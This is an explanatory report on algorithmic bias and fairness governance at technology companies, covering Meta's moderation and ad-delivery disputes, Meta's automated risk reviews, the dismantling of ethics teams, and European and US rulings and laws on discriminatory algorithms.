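The best evidence for datasheets comes from an experiment in *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (Boyd, 2021), which asked 23 participants to work with a dataset that had deliberate ethical problems. The 11 who also received a datasheet mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the other 12. The study was small, though, and the participants didn't have to delay a real product to act on what they noticed.

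In practice, developers often leave the most useful parts of a model card blank. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently, while the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact were among the emptiest. Many of these developers did not have to pass a review, so a company's internal cards may be more complete.

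Paperwork can also satisfy a rule without improving the product. Deng and colleagues' interviews include an example from one company, where fairness analyses raised a model's score. No published study seems to have compared launches with and without these documents. They probably help when a reviewer reads them and has the authority to act, but there is little direct evidence.

### Automated risk reviews at Meta

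Meta traditionally relied on people to review product changes for risks to privacy and society. In May 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* reported on internal documents about a plan to automate up to 90% of these reviews. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself verifies that it has met the requirements before launching. heise online's *Internal documents* adds that Meta announced the change to staff in March and began phasing it in during April and May.

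Meta argued that automation would speed up simple decisions and free experts for "novel and complex issues". It told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions". Automation could also make reviews more consistent, because software with fixed rules gives the same result for identical answers, even when two people might judge the change differently. Meta also claimed that language models were starting to do better than people in some policy areas, according to The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection*. The company said products in the EU, where the law requires separate assessments, would keep their own review process.

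Critics doubted that the automation would stop at low-risk decisions, and the documents showed that Meta was considering it for AI safety, risks to young people, and the handling of violent content and falsehoods. TechRepublic's *Meta's Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, 'Creating Higher Risks' Says Former Exec* (2025) repeats a former executive's warning about faster launches with less scrutiny. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that most engineers aren't privacy experts and that some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises. EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight*, citing The Information, reports that privacy teams might lose authority over decisions to delay a launch.

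Meta disputed NPR's account. IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach* reports that Rob Sherman, the company's deputy chief privacy officer, complained of "unfortunate mischaracterizations" and said that AI wasn't making risk decisions. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as a decision. If experts write the rules and software applies them to a questionnaire, Meta can say that people decided, even though nobody looked at the particular product.

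Microsoft also uses a questionnaire. Its employees answer a few factual questions about a generative AI product, and software selects the requirements that apply. The form is therefore not unusual, and the number of products an expert still examines matters more.

Business Insider reported in October 2025 that Meta was laying off staff in its risk organisation who did the reviews, because automation had replaced much of their manual work. Meta doesn't seem to have published an error rate for the automated reviews. It could estimate one by having experts recheck a random sample of approved products without seeing the original decision.

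NPR's report doesn't deal specifically with bias between groups, but a questionnaire can miss bias that the engineer answering it hasn't noticed. Suppose an engineer changes a feed's ranking without realising that it halves the views of posts in one dialect. When asked whether the change affects any group differently, the engineer honestly answers no. A human reviewer might ask to see results by group, although an overworked one might accept the answer.

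### Monitoring after release

Under the 2022 Standard, Microsoft's teams decide before release how often to repeat their fairness tests. If a later result misses a target, they consult the reviewers and make a plan to meet it. They also have to list what they monitor, which problems take priority, and when to involve the Office of Responsible AI.

A dashboard can show error rates by group and send an alert when one gets too high, but small samples cause false alarms. Suppose a moderation team expects a false positive rate of 5% for group A and sets an alert at 7%. If it checks 200 harmless posts a week, chance alone will trigger the alert about one week in eight. With 2,000 posts, that would almost never happen. The team also needs people to label the posts and a way to tell which group the people who wrote them belong to. Microsoft's published examples of dashboards don't break errors down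 by group. The engineers behind its "Ask Microsoft" sales and support agent, for example, track delays, errors, usage and user feedback.

User complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. Microsoft states in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that product teams must have a repeatable process for collecting feedback and dealing with problems after release. After a serious incident, staff typically analyse what went wrong and use the findings to make lasting improvements.

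But the number of complaints is a poor measure of bias because some groups complain less. In the moderation example, the classifier wrongly removes 100 posts from group A and 40 from group B. If authors appeal 10% of the wrong removals in group A and 40% in group B, the platform receives 10 justified appeals from group A and 16 from group B, so group B would appear to have the bigger problem.

Some reporting channels are designed for failures other than bias. Microsoft's security response centre received more than 11,000 reports in 2025, and over 600 became full AI safety or security cases. The centre classified 13% of the cases as "AI-derived harm", and the reports were most often about malicious use, weapons and attempts to make systems run unauthorised commands. Someone who suspects that a feed hides women's posts would have little reason to contact a security team, and usually couldn't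 supply the evidence it needs.

When monitoring finds a serious fault, the quickest response is often a rollback, or returning to the previous version. Microsoft's 2022 Standard requires each team to document how long it would take to roll back the whole system, turn off a single feature, or release a corrected model. A gradual release makes a rollback easier because fewer people have the new version when the fault appears. A rollback doesn't restore the views creators lost, though, and clicks from the faulty period remain in the logs. Unless engineers remove or correct for that data, the next model may learn the same bias from it.

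## Fairness work and commercial goals

Repairing a biased system takes engineers' time, can delay a launch and sometimes lowers revenue, so fairness work competes with a company's other plans. Companies rarely publish how they make these trade-offs. The best-documented cases come from Facebook, now Meta, because its employees have leaked so much internal information and the company once paid for an outside review and published the results.

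### Account suspensions on Instagram

In 2019, researchers at Facebook examined new software that automatically disabled Instagram accounts for bullying and other violations. It was about 50% more likely to disable the accounts of users whose activity suggested they were Black than those of users who seemed to be white. The Hill's *Facebook researchers say findings on racial bias were ignored by superiors* attributes this figure to three current and former employees who spoke to NBC News. They said managers told the researchers to stop and not to share their findings with colleagues. Business Insider's *Black Instagram users were 50% more likely than white users to have* (2020) adds that Instagram then adopted a slightly different version of the software but didn't let staff study it for racial bias.

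The 50% figure doesn't prove that the software was unfair. If it disabled 2 in every 1,000 white users' accounts and 3 in every 1,000 Black users' accounts, the fairness of that gap would depend partly on how many of those accounts had broken the rules. The researchers also had to guess users' race from their activity. Facebook called their method flawed, and Alex Schultz, a vice president, told The Hill that the company hadn't "ignored research" but had set extra standards for analysing bias. A flawed method is a reason to repeat a study with a better one, but employees complained that nobody could do this.

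Fairness work got money and staff once the criticism was public. In June 2020, during the protests over racism in the United States, Instagram promised to review how it might be underserving some groups, its head wrote that September in *An Update on Our Equity Work* (Mosseri, 2020). It also set up an Equity Team to look for bias in its algorithms, according to the BBC's *Facebook and Instagram to examine racist algorithms*. By April 2021 the team had introduced model cards and worked with three of Instagram's largest product groups, and planned to reach all the others within 18 months. *Equity updates* (Brooks, Houston and Wadsworth, 2021) describes this work but gives no suspension rates by race. That November, Meta was looking into whether its platforms treated users differently by race, according to MPR News' *Facebook will examine whether it treats Black users differently* (2021). Its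 own researchers had been working on that question two years earlier.

### Weighting hate speech by harm

Another dispute was over which hate speech Facebook's software should delete. The Washington Post reported on it in November 2021, using internal documents.

In 2019, Facebook's researchers asked more than 10,000 users to rate 75 examples of hate speech. Of the ten that users rated worst, five attacked Black people and two attacked LGBTQ people. The researchers expected executives to ask what conservatives thought, so they also visited White conservatives in Southern states, who gave similar answers. But about 90% of the removable hate speech that the software was finding expressed contempt or disgust for White people and men, or called them inferior, according to a document from April 2020. The period this figure covers is unclear.

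Facebook's public statistics did not show how much harm its software prevented. In 2019 the company said the software caught more than 80% of hate speech, but a simple count gives "men are pigs" the same weight as the worst racist abuse. If users write 900 mild posts and 100 severe ones, and the software removes 800 of the mild posts and 10 of the severe ones, it has caught 81% of the hate speech. But if a severe post does 20 times as much harm as a mild one, the software has prevented only 34% of the harm.

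In December 2019, the researchers proposed that the software automatically delete hate speech against only five groups: Black people, Jews, Muslims, LGBTQ people and people of mixed race. Facebook would still delete direct threats against anyone, and users could report other posts to human moderators. The researchers hoped to add more groups after retraining the software.

Joel Kaplan, the vice president for public policy, and other executives rejected the main part of the plan in February 2020. They thought it protected too few groups, since the software would no longer delete attacks on women or Mexicans, for example. A document prepared for Kaplan also warned that some "conservative partners" might object. The executives did approve one change, to stop automatically deleting posts that attacked White people, men and Americans.

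Facebook's spokesman, quoted in Axios' *Facebook sidelined hate speech study* (2021), said the full plan would have meant "fewer automated removals of hate speech". The objection was reasonable, because two of the ten worst-rated examples were violent comments about women and Mexicans. But the change Facebook adopted also reduced automated removals, and on its own it did not help catch more of the posts that users found worst.

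The Post's first report on the project, *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments* (Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly, 2020), had been more favourable. It described a "major overhaul", still in its early stages, that would make the software better at detecting slurs against minorities. A year later, the Post reported that executives had turned down most of the original plan.

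Facebook had also hired outside civil rights auditors in 2018. Laura Murphy, who led them, said the company told her that it "does not capture data" on which groups hate speech attacked. But the researchers had plainly collected some of this data.

### The review of Arabic and Hebrew moderation

Meta still didn't routinely collect that data when it commissioned a review of its moderation during the May 2021 violence in Israel and Palestine. The Oversight Board, an outside body that rules on Meta's moderation decisions, had asked for an independent check for bias. The consultancy BSR published its findings in September 2022.

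BSR found unintentional bias but no sign that Meta had meant to favour either side. Meta wrongly removed more Arabic posts than Hebrew ones, relative to the number of users. It had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking moderators in the weeks before the crisis, so more rule-breaking posts in Hebrew stayed up. Its rules against praising terrorist organisations, which partly reflect US law, affected Palestinians most because Hamas governs Gaza. A contractor copying names from a US government list also blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa, which people were using for one of Islam's holiest mosques, because the list included a group called the Al Aqsa Brigade.

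BSR had no data on how often posts in each language broke the rules, so it couldn't say what removal rates should have been. It also couldn't tell whether antisemitic posts had increased, because Meta didn't record which group a hateful post attacked.

Meta (2022) promised to carry out 10 of BSR's 21 recommendations in full and four in part. It said it would study six more and take no action on one. The table shows what happened to some of them.

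| Recommendation | Meta's answer in 2022 | Outcome by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Build a working Hebrew classifier | Already launched | Complete |
| Send Arabic posts to reviewers who know the dialect | Would study it | Complete, launched November 2024 |
| Respond faster to reports from outside groups by adding staff and resources | Yes, in part | Complete |
| Publish the number of government requests to remove posts | Yes | In progress |
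| Tell users exactly how a post broke the rules | Yes, in part | No further action |
| Track how much hate speech attacks each group | Would study it | No further action |

In its final update, Meta (2025) counts 16 recommendations as fully implemented. Four of them describe things it was doing before the review. Meta also counts the recommendation on outside reports, although its update mentions clearer rules and better tools for that channel but no extra staff. Meta said that it lacked the resources to track hate speech by target and that broader policy changes took precedence.

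A completed tool can also have gaps. The Middle East Institute reports that soon after 7 October 2023, Meta admitted internally that it wasn't using its Hebrew classifier on Instagram comments because it had too little data. In August 2024, The New Arab's *Documents reveal Meta’s bias in moderating Arabic content over Hebrew* described leaked documents and a former employee's claim that Meta still moderated the two languages through different processes. Meta replied that it had "multiple systems in place" to measure accuracy in Hebrew, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT*. *Israel and Palestine*, by the campaign group ARTICLE 19, said Meta was still removing too much content about Palestine two years after the review.

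In June 2025, Meta rejected accusations of bias and pointed out that no other company had commissioned and published such a review of this conflict (Meta, 2025). Meta deserves some credit for doing so, because a company that never orders a review can't be criticized for leaving its recommendations unfinished.

### How a classifier learns to misread a dialect

BSR thought Meta's classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects, because it is less common and the reviewers who labeled the training data often may not have understood it. If reviewers mistake a harmless phrase for a threat, the classifier learns to make the same mistake on every post that contains it.

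Sap and colleagues showed the same process in English in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019). In datasets widely used to train such classifiers, tweets with features of African American English were more likely to have a label such as "offensive". Classifiers trained on these labels were up to twice as likely to label tweets in that dialect offensive as they were other tweets. When the researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably written in, the annotators were less likely to label it offensive. So part of the bias came from missing context, which is fairly easy to supply.

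This could produce a gap like Instagram's even in software that never receives data on anyone's race. Nobody has shown that it caused Instagram's gap, because Facebook didn't publish the researchers' analysis.

According to an internal document cited in *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, Facebook's algorithms for detecting terrorist content in Arabic were wrong 77% of the time in the Middle East and North Africa. This presumably means that 77% of the posts they flagged were not terrorist content, because a system that misjudged 77% of all posts would have been unusable.

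### How far to trust the leaks

Leaks can't show how often executives reject fairness work. People usually leak documents because they lost an argument inside the company. An engineer whose fairness fix went live without trouble has no reason to call a reporter, and a reporter would have little reason to write about it. The evidence also varies in quality. The Instagram figure depends on what three people told NBC News, while the Post had both documents and sources for the hate speech dispute.

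Leaks are more useful for learning what happened in a particular case, especially when other kinds of evidence support them. A leak, an auditor's complaint and a review that Meta paid for all describe Meta's failure to record whom hate speech targets, and in 2025 the company confirmed that it would not start recording this.

### Persuading product teams without authority

Fairness staff at many companies describe similar problems in interviews, which are less tied to public scandals. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, mostly in late 2019. Eleven did fairness work voluntarily, on top of their official jobs. Organisations most often acted because of bad publicity or the fear of it, and some staff used that fear to win arguments by asking in meetings, "What if ProPublica found out about...?" Several companies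 created a full-time team only after volunteers had found possible bias in a model about to launch.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is based on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Product teams were generally friendly to these staff but didn't have to do what they asked. One former engineer said that sometimes no vice president would back the ethics team if an ethical problem threatened to delay a launch. Product managers controlled the schedule and the budget, so a fairness specialist who wanted a dataset relabelled often had to ask them to pay for it.

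Leaders set launch dates partly to satisfy investors, and ethics staff often saw a model only after engineers had trained it. By then, there might be time for a small correction but not for collecting new data. Engineers in other studies described the same time pressure. Ethics staff had better experiences when they joined at the design stage, when their suggestions could change the product without delaying it.

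Targets for engagement and revenue also work against fairness, though less obviously. Suppose a team has to increase the time people spend on an app by 1% this quarter and has found changes that would increase it by 1.1%. A fairness fix that reduces that time by 0.2% would make the team miss its target. An A/B test would show the loss within weeks, but any benefit, such as fewer people leaving the app over several years, would come too late for this quarter and probably count towards another team's results. A doctoral student who had interned at a large company told Ali and colleagues that his job was to prove that the company would lose more money by not slowing harmful content than by slowing it, but that he never saw strong enough evidence.

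Companies apply these targets to individual employees through performance reviews. An engineer who delays a launch to investigate a fairness problem may have no results to report for the quarter, and volunteers told Rakova and colleagues that they had trouble fitting the work into their evaluations. Ethics staff also took risks by objecting. One man who had started the AI ethics work at his company left because he expected to become its whistleblower and would have had no protection. Ali and colleagues found that people from marginalised groups felt these risks most, often because they felt obliged to speak up.

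Ethics staff lacked authority, so they relied on persuasion. One avoided the word "fairness" and told teams, "I'm here to help you make a better product". This argument works well when bias also makes the product worse, as with face analysis software that misclassifies darker-skinned women. It is less convincing when fixing the bias makes the product slower, more expensive or less engaging.

*Owning Ethics*, an earlier paper by Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), gives a cultural explanation. As Ali and colleagues summarise it, ethics work conflicts with three beliefs common in technology companies: that problems have technical solutions, that the most talented people rise to the top, and that the market should decide. Ali and colleagues put more weight on launches, metrics and reorganisations, which executives can change more easily than beliefs. A few of their interviewees worked at companies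 that required an impact assessment at the start of a project and a committee's approval for sensitive uses, and they mostly liked these requirements.

Both studies have a selection problem. Ali and colleagues contacted over 150 people, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. People with a grievance may have been more willing to talk, or more afraid to. But the researchers also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies whether they had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at work. Only one of the six who replied had. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that many ethics teams reach few of the people who make product decisions.

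### What happened to the specialist teams

Several of the teams behind well-known fairness research have since broken up. Timnit Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades* and *Datasheets for Datasets*, left Google in December 2020 in a dispute over a research paper. She said she was fired, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Two months later, the company fired Margaret Mitchell, who had led its ethical AI team with Gebru and was first author of *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. Twitter laid off most of its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022, days after Elon Musk bought the company. In March 2023, Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team, which had helped product teams apply the company's principles, but it kept the Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules and reviews sensitive uses.

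In September 2022 Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, which had looked for long-term harms from its products. Fortune (2022) linked this to cost cutting at a time of shrinking profits. According to GamesIndustry.biz's *Meta disbands Responsible Innovation team*, a spokesperson said that the company still shared the team's goals but preferred separate teams for specific issues, and Meta expected most of the staff to stay in other jobs. In January 2023, Meta's *Responsible AI* (2023) still described a central team whose work included reducing bias in ad delivery. Later that year the company split up that team too, moving most of its members into generative AI and the rest into AI infrastructure. Bastian's *Meta splits Responsible AI team between generative AI and AI infrastructure* quotes the company as saying this would help it "better scale to meet our future needs".

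A serious argument for spreading fairness specialists across product teams is that they will be closer to the products. Engineers complain that central fairness teams arrive late and comment on outdated designs. A specialist on the product team can object to a bad training label before anyone has used it.

But that specialist may then report to the manager whose launch the objection would delay. Moving people around also breaks up the relationships that ethics staff depend on and scatters what they have learned. The intern Ali and colleagues interviewed had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out what earlier projects had tried. Spreading specialists out probably works best if a central office can still delay or refuse a launch. Microsoft has kept roughly this arrangement.

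Support for this work at Meta weakened further in 2025. In January the company ended its diversity programmes and told staff it would replace "equity and inclusion programs" with practices that "mitigate bias for all", according to a memo quoted in Platformer's *Meta just killed its diversity, equity and inclusion program*. Roy Austin, who had built Meta's civil rights team and announced the study of how its platforms treated Black users, left the same week (Axios, 2025). In April the Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, quit Meta's outside advisory group over the changes to its diversity policies, according to Capacity Media's *Meta slammed over DEI and moderation cuts* (2025). Its letter also criticised Meta for not consulting the group. In May, Meta reorganised its AI teams again to release products faster (Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google*, 2025).

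Microsoft's central office, by contrast, was still reviewing generative AI products in 2026. Outsiders can't easily tell how many fairness specialists these companies still employ, because people who move to a product team often keep doing similar work under another title.

### The business case and its limits

Fairness work can pay for itself, because a product that works for more people has a bigger market. Project Vibe, an internal Facebook study from 2018, warned that Black users were "in danger" of leaving over how the company enforced its hate speech rules. According to a report from February 2021, the number of Black adults using Facebook each month had fallen by about 480,000 (2.7%) in one month, to 17.3 million. The report doesn't establish that moderation drove them away, and younger Black users were also moving to TikTok.

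Fairness work can also reduce legal risk and protect a company's reputation. Some of the staff Rakova and colleagues interviewed argued that it is much cheaper to fix a problem before launch than after it has harmed people and reached the news. The people Ali and colleagues interviewed agreed that regulation would make executives take the work more seriously, especially if it came with fines. Without such pressure, the financial case for fairness work is weakest when a fix keeps costing money. Meta's system for reducing bias in housing ads made those ads more expensive to deliver, and the company built it only after the government took legal action.

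The business case also depends on the size of the group. Suppose that fixing a classifier for one dialect costs $2 million a year and keeps 1% of that dialect's users from leaving, and that each user brings in $50 a year. If the dialect has 17 million users, the fix preserves $8.5 million in annual revenue. If it has 300,000, the fix preserves only $150,000 and loses money, even though a wrongly deleted post harms each user just as much.

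Even a large group of users may be poorly served. Arabic was Facebook's third most common language in 2021, yet both its software and its moderators struggled with the dialects, according to MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021). India had more Facebook users than any other country, but in 2019 the moderation algorithm supported only 4 of the country's 22 official languages. Part of the problem is technical, since a classifier needs a lot of text in each language. But current and former employees told the Post that Facebook often dismissed policies that would help one country or group because they were not "scalable" around the world.

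## What courts and regulators have found and required

Courts and some regulators can make a company answer questions, whereas leaks and interviews depend on people who choose to talk. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand the other's documents and question its employees under oath. The Défenseur des droits, France's equality body, can obtain information from private companies, according to its *Rapport annuel d’activité 2025* (2026). A formal finding also pressures a company to respond, even if only to disagree.

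Legal records are also incomplete. A complaint contains one side's allegations, and many cases, including the US case over Meta's housing ads, settle before a judge decides the facts.

### Two rulings on Facebook's job ads

Global Witness's tests couldn't show what data Facebook used to deliver job ads, but a hearing in the Netherlands provided some of that information. Berty Bannor is a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, the women's rights group that brought the complaint with Global Witness. In Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, she said Meta accepted at the hearing that its algorithm uses data such as age, interests, location and gender to decide who sees which ad.

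EU law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, and the law allows it only in narrow cases. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) gives the example of a women's clothing brand that hires only women as models. Indirect discrimination is lawful if the practice serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht* (2025) points out that an organisation is responsible even if it didn't realise that its AI system was discriminating indirectly.

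The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on 18 February 2025 that Meta's Irish company had discriminated indirectly by gender. Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants, summarises the reasoning:

1. Offering job ads on Facebook is a service, so Dutch equal treatment law applies to the company that provides it.
2. Global Witness's research was enough to create a presumption of indirect discrimination, which Meta then had to rebut.
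3. Meta failed to rebut it.
4. Without monitoring, the algorithm can promote stereotypes. Meta therefore has a duty of care to investigate how far this happens and to neutralise it, and it hadn't shown that it met this duty.

The second step is the most useful for outside auditors. Global Witness didn't have to rule out differences in users' qualifications or interests, because the company, which could see inside the system, had to provide the explanation.

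The fourth step requires more than removing gender from the model, because the algorithm also learns from users' clicks, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. The complainants had also found that some age groups saw certain ads more often, but Bannor said the institute found no age discrimination.

Meta argued throughout the Dutch case that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. The institute ruled anyway, but its decisions don't bind companies. Dotto reports that if the case went to court, the judges would have to consider the institute's findings. A Dutch lawyer told her the ruling could also lead to fines from the data protection regulator or orders to change specific algorithms.

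The Défenseur des droits reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025, finding that Facebook's system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender" (translation quoted in HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*). Although that sounds like direct discrimination, the French body classed it as indirect, which leaves Meta room to argue that the practice is justified. In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argue that some algorithmic bias should count as direct discrimination, which would usually remove that defence.

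The French body recommended that Meta make its job ads non-discriminatory and gave it three months to report what it had done. "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options," a Meta spokesperson told Reuters.

The deadline passed in early 2026, and neither side appears to have announced any measures. The Défenseur des droits' *Dossier de presse* (2026), which presents the institution's main work of 2025, doesn't mention the Facebook decision. In October 2026, Anadolu Ajansı reported the deadline but no outcome. If an organisation ignores a recommendation, the Défenseur des droits can order it to act by a set date and, if it still doesn't comply, publish a special report naming it. The institution can't impose a fine for ignoring the recommendation, so publicity is its main remaining way to put pressure on Meta.

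In October 2025, a court in Amsterdam ruled against Meta in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. Facebook and Instagram offered a chronological feed, but the option wasn't prominent and switched off when the user closed the app, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom* (2026) reports that Meta lost its appeal on 11 March 2026. The case was about users' choice of feed, not discrimination. But it shows that Dutch judges are willing to give Meta binding orders about how its ranking works, which the job-ad complainants could seek too.

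### What EU law requires of platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess "systemic risks" every year. These include risks to the right to non-discrimination, and the assessment must cover recommender and advertising systems. The platform must then reduce the risks it finds, pay an independent auditor to check its compliance, and publish reports on both. The first reports came out in late November 2024. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

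Unlike Meta's US settlement, the DSA does not set a fairness metric or a maximum acceptable gap. A platform can describe a risk of discrimination and list the teams and policies that deal with it without publishing any numbers. A coalition of civil society groups analysed the first reports and complained that the reports gave little data on whether the measures worked and focused more on users' posts than on the platforms' own design.

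Another DSA rule bans ads based on profiling with especially sensitive data, such as ethnicity or religion. Gender isn't in that category, so the rule doesn't stop a platform from using gender to decide who sees a job ad.

The law may help outsiders more than the reports do, because it lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

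The EU AI Act classes AI for recruitment as high-risk, and expressly includes systems that place targeted job ads. Providers of these systems will have to examine their training data for possible biases, keep logs, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Feeds and most other recommender systems aren't on the high-risk list.

These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027. A system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly. Large platforms change their models often, so the exemption may not last long for them, although companies will probably argue about what counts as a significant change.

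### The federal retreat and the state laws

In the United States, the federal government has moved away from disparate impact, the main legal theory behind algorithmic discrimination cases. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give the lowest priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, on the grounds that such liability practically forces businesses to engage in racial balancing. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, then decided that by the end of September 2025 it would close its pending complaints based only on disparate impact.

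Workers and job applicants can still sue over disparate impact, because Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991 and the president can't repeal a statute. But most of them can't see how a model treated other people, and they have lost an agency that could have investigated for them. The president's policy may also help explain why Meta's housing-ad settlement apparently ended without an extension.

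A second order, from July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. It cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, as Gemini's image generator had done. The order doesn't regulate what companies sell to anyone else, but a company that sells the same model to the government and the public has some reason to meet the government's terms for all its customers.

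Colorado passed the broadest state law on algorithmic bias in 2024. It would have required developers and users of AI in areas such as hiring, lending and housing to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Lawmakers postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that is due to take effect in January 2027. The new law mostly requires companies to tell people when software plays a part in an important decision, explain unfavourable results and offer human review. It does not impose a general duty to look for bias.

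Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, make anti-bias testing relevant to an employer's defense against a discrimination claim. This gives employers less reason to avoid testing, since a company with no tests would have less evidence to offer in court.

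In December 2025, another executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order singled out Colorado's original law and argued that its ban on algorithmic discrimination could force models to produce false results.

### Whether mandatory audits work

The best evidence on compulsory bias audits comes from New York City, which has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law covers software that substantially helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year, and must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

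The audit calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If a tool recommends 30% of men and 21% of women for an interview, the women's ratio is 21/30, or 0.7, which would fail the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can publish the 0.7 and keep using the tool.

To check compliance for *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, much as a job seeker would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

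The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law. Some probably used no such software, and others could decide that their software didn't "substantially" help, because a recruiter made the final choice. An outsider can't tell which explanation applies without an audit report, so Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" instead of non-compliance. Employers with bad results also have a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover them, since a published ratio of 0.7 could help an applicant sue. If they do that, the published audits would make hiring software look fairer than it is.

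The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its law on hiring software in December 2025. The city agency in charge had surveyed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The agency relied mostly on complaints, and it had received two in two years. When the auditors called the city's helpline to ask about hiring software, three-quarters of the calls didn't reach the right place.

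Few candidates will complain about software they don't know an employer used, so two complaints are almost no guide to how often employers broke the law. There is strong evidence from New York that an audit law fails when employers decide whether it applies to them and nobody checks. The evidence on whether audits reduce bias is much weaker, because so few employers published an audit.

### Whether a software vendor is liable

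The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) tells employers that they are responsible when their hiring algorithms discriminate, and that selecting directly by race, age or sex is nearly always forbidden. But employers often buy this software and can't inspect it. *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in federal court in California, tests whether the vendor can also be liable.

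Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. Workday replied that its customers make the hiring decisions.

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let part of the case proceed. She rejected Mobley's argument that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination. But she accepted that Workday could be the employers' "agent", because he alleged that they had handed it a traditional part of their job, rejecting candidates. On this reasoning, software that only applies an employer's own criteria, as a spreadsheet filter does, wouldn't make its vendor an agent. The EEOC, under the previous administration, had supported Mobley on the agent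 question a few months earlier.

In May 2025, Lin allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age discrimination claim. The group could be very large, because Workday had told the court that its software had been used to reject 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period.

These early rulings decided only who could be sued and who could take part, not whether Workday's software discriminates. Mobley's rejections alone can't show that it does, since a strong candidate can also be rejected 100 times in crowded fields. If the case continues, the applicants' lawyers can demand scores and outcomes by age, which no outside auditor could obtain. Audits under Local Law 144 would not have produced this evidence even with perfect compliance, because they don't cover age.

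### When the fix is itself challenged

If an engineer finds a ratio of 0.7, leaving the tool alone invites a claim of disparate impact, but changing it to help women may lead men to claim unequal treatment.

The simplest fix is to lower the cut-off for women until 24% of them get an interview, which raises the ratio to 0.8. US law probably forbids this. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs by race, sex, religion or national origin on employment-related tests, and a hiring model looks a lot like such a test.

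Lawyers disagree about whether other fixes, which use the same cut-off for everyone, are legal. The stricter view starts from *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled that the city of New Haven had discriminated by throwing out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters. The city had done so because white candidates did much better than Black ones and it feared a lawsuit, but it lacked strong evidence that it would have lost. In a separate opinion, Justice Scalia complained that disparate-impact law puts "a racial thumb on the scales". On the stricter view, retraining a model because of its results by race is a decision based on race, whatever the engineers change.

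The legal scholar Pauline Kim takes the opposite view in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022). She argues that many ways of removing bias don't count as unequal treatment, because nobody is entitled to the results of a flawed model. The New Haven firefighters in *Ricci* had studied for an exam and lost promotions they had earned under its rules, whereas someone who ranked higher only because a model was flawed loses nothing comparable when it is fixed. *Ricci* gives this view some support, since the Court said employers may consider, before they give a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity.

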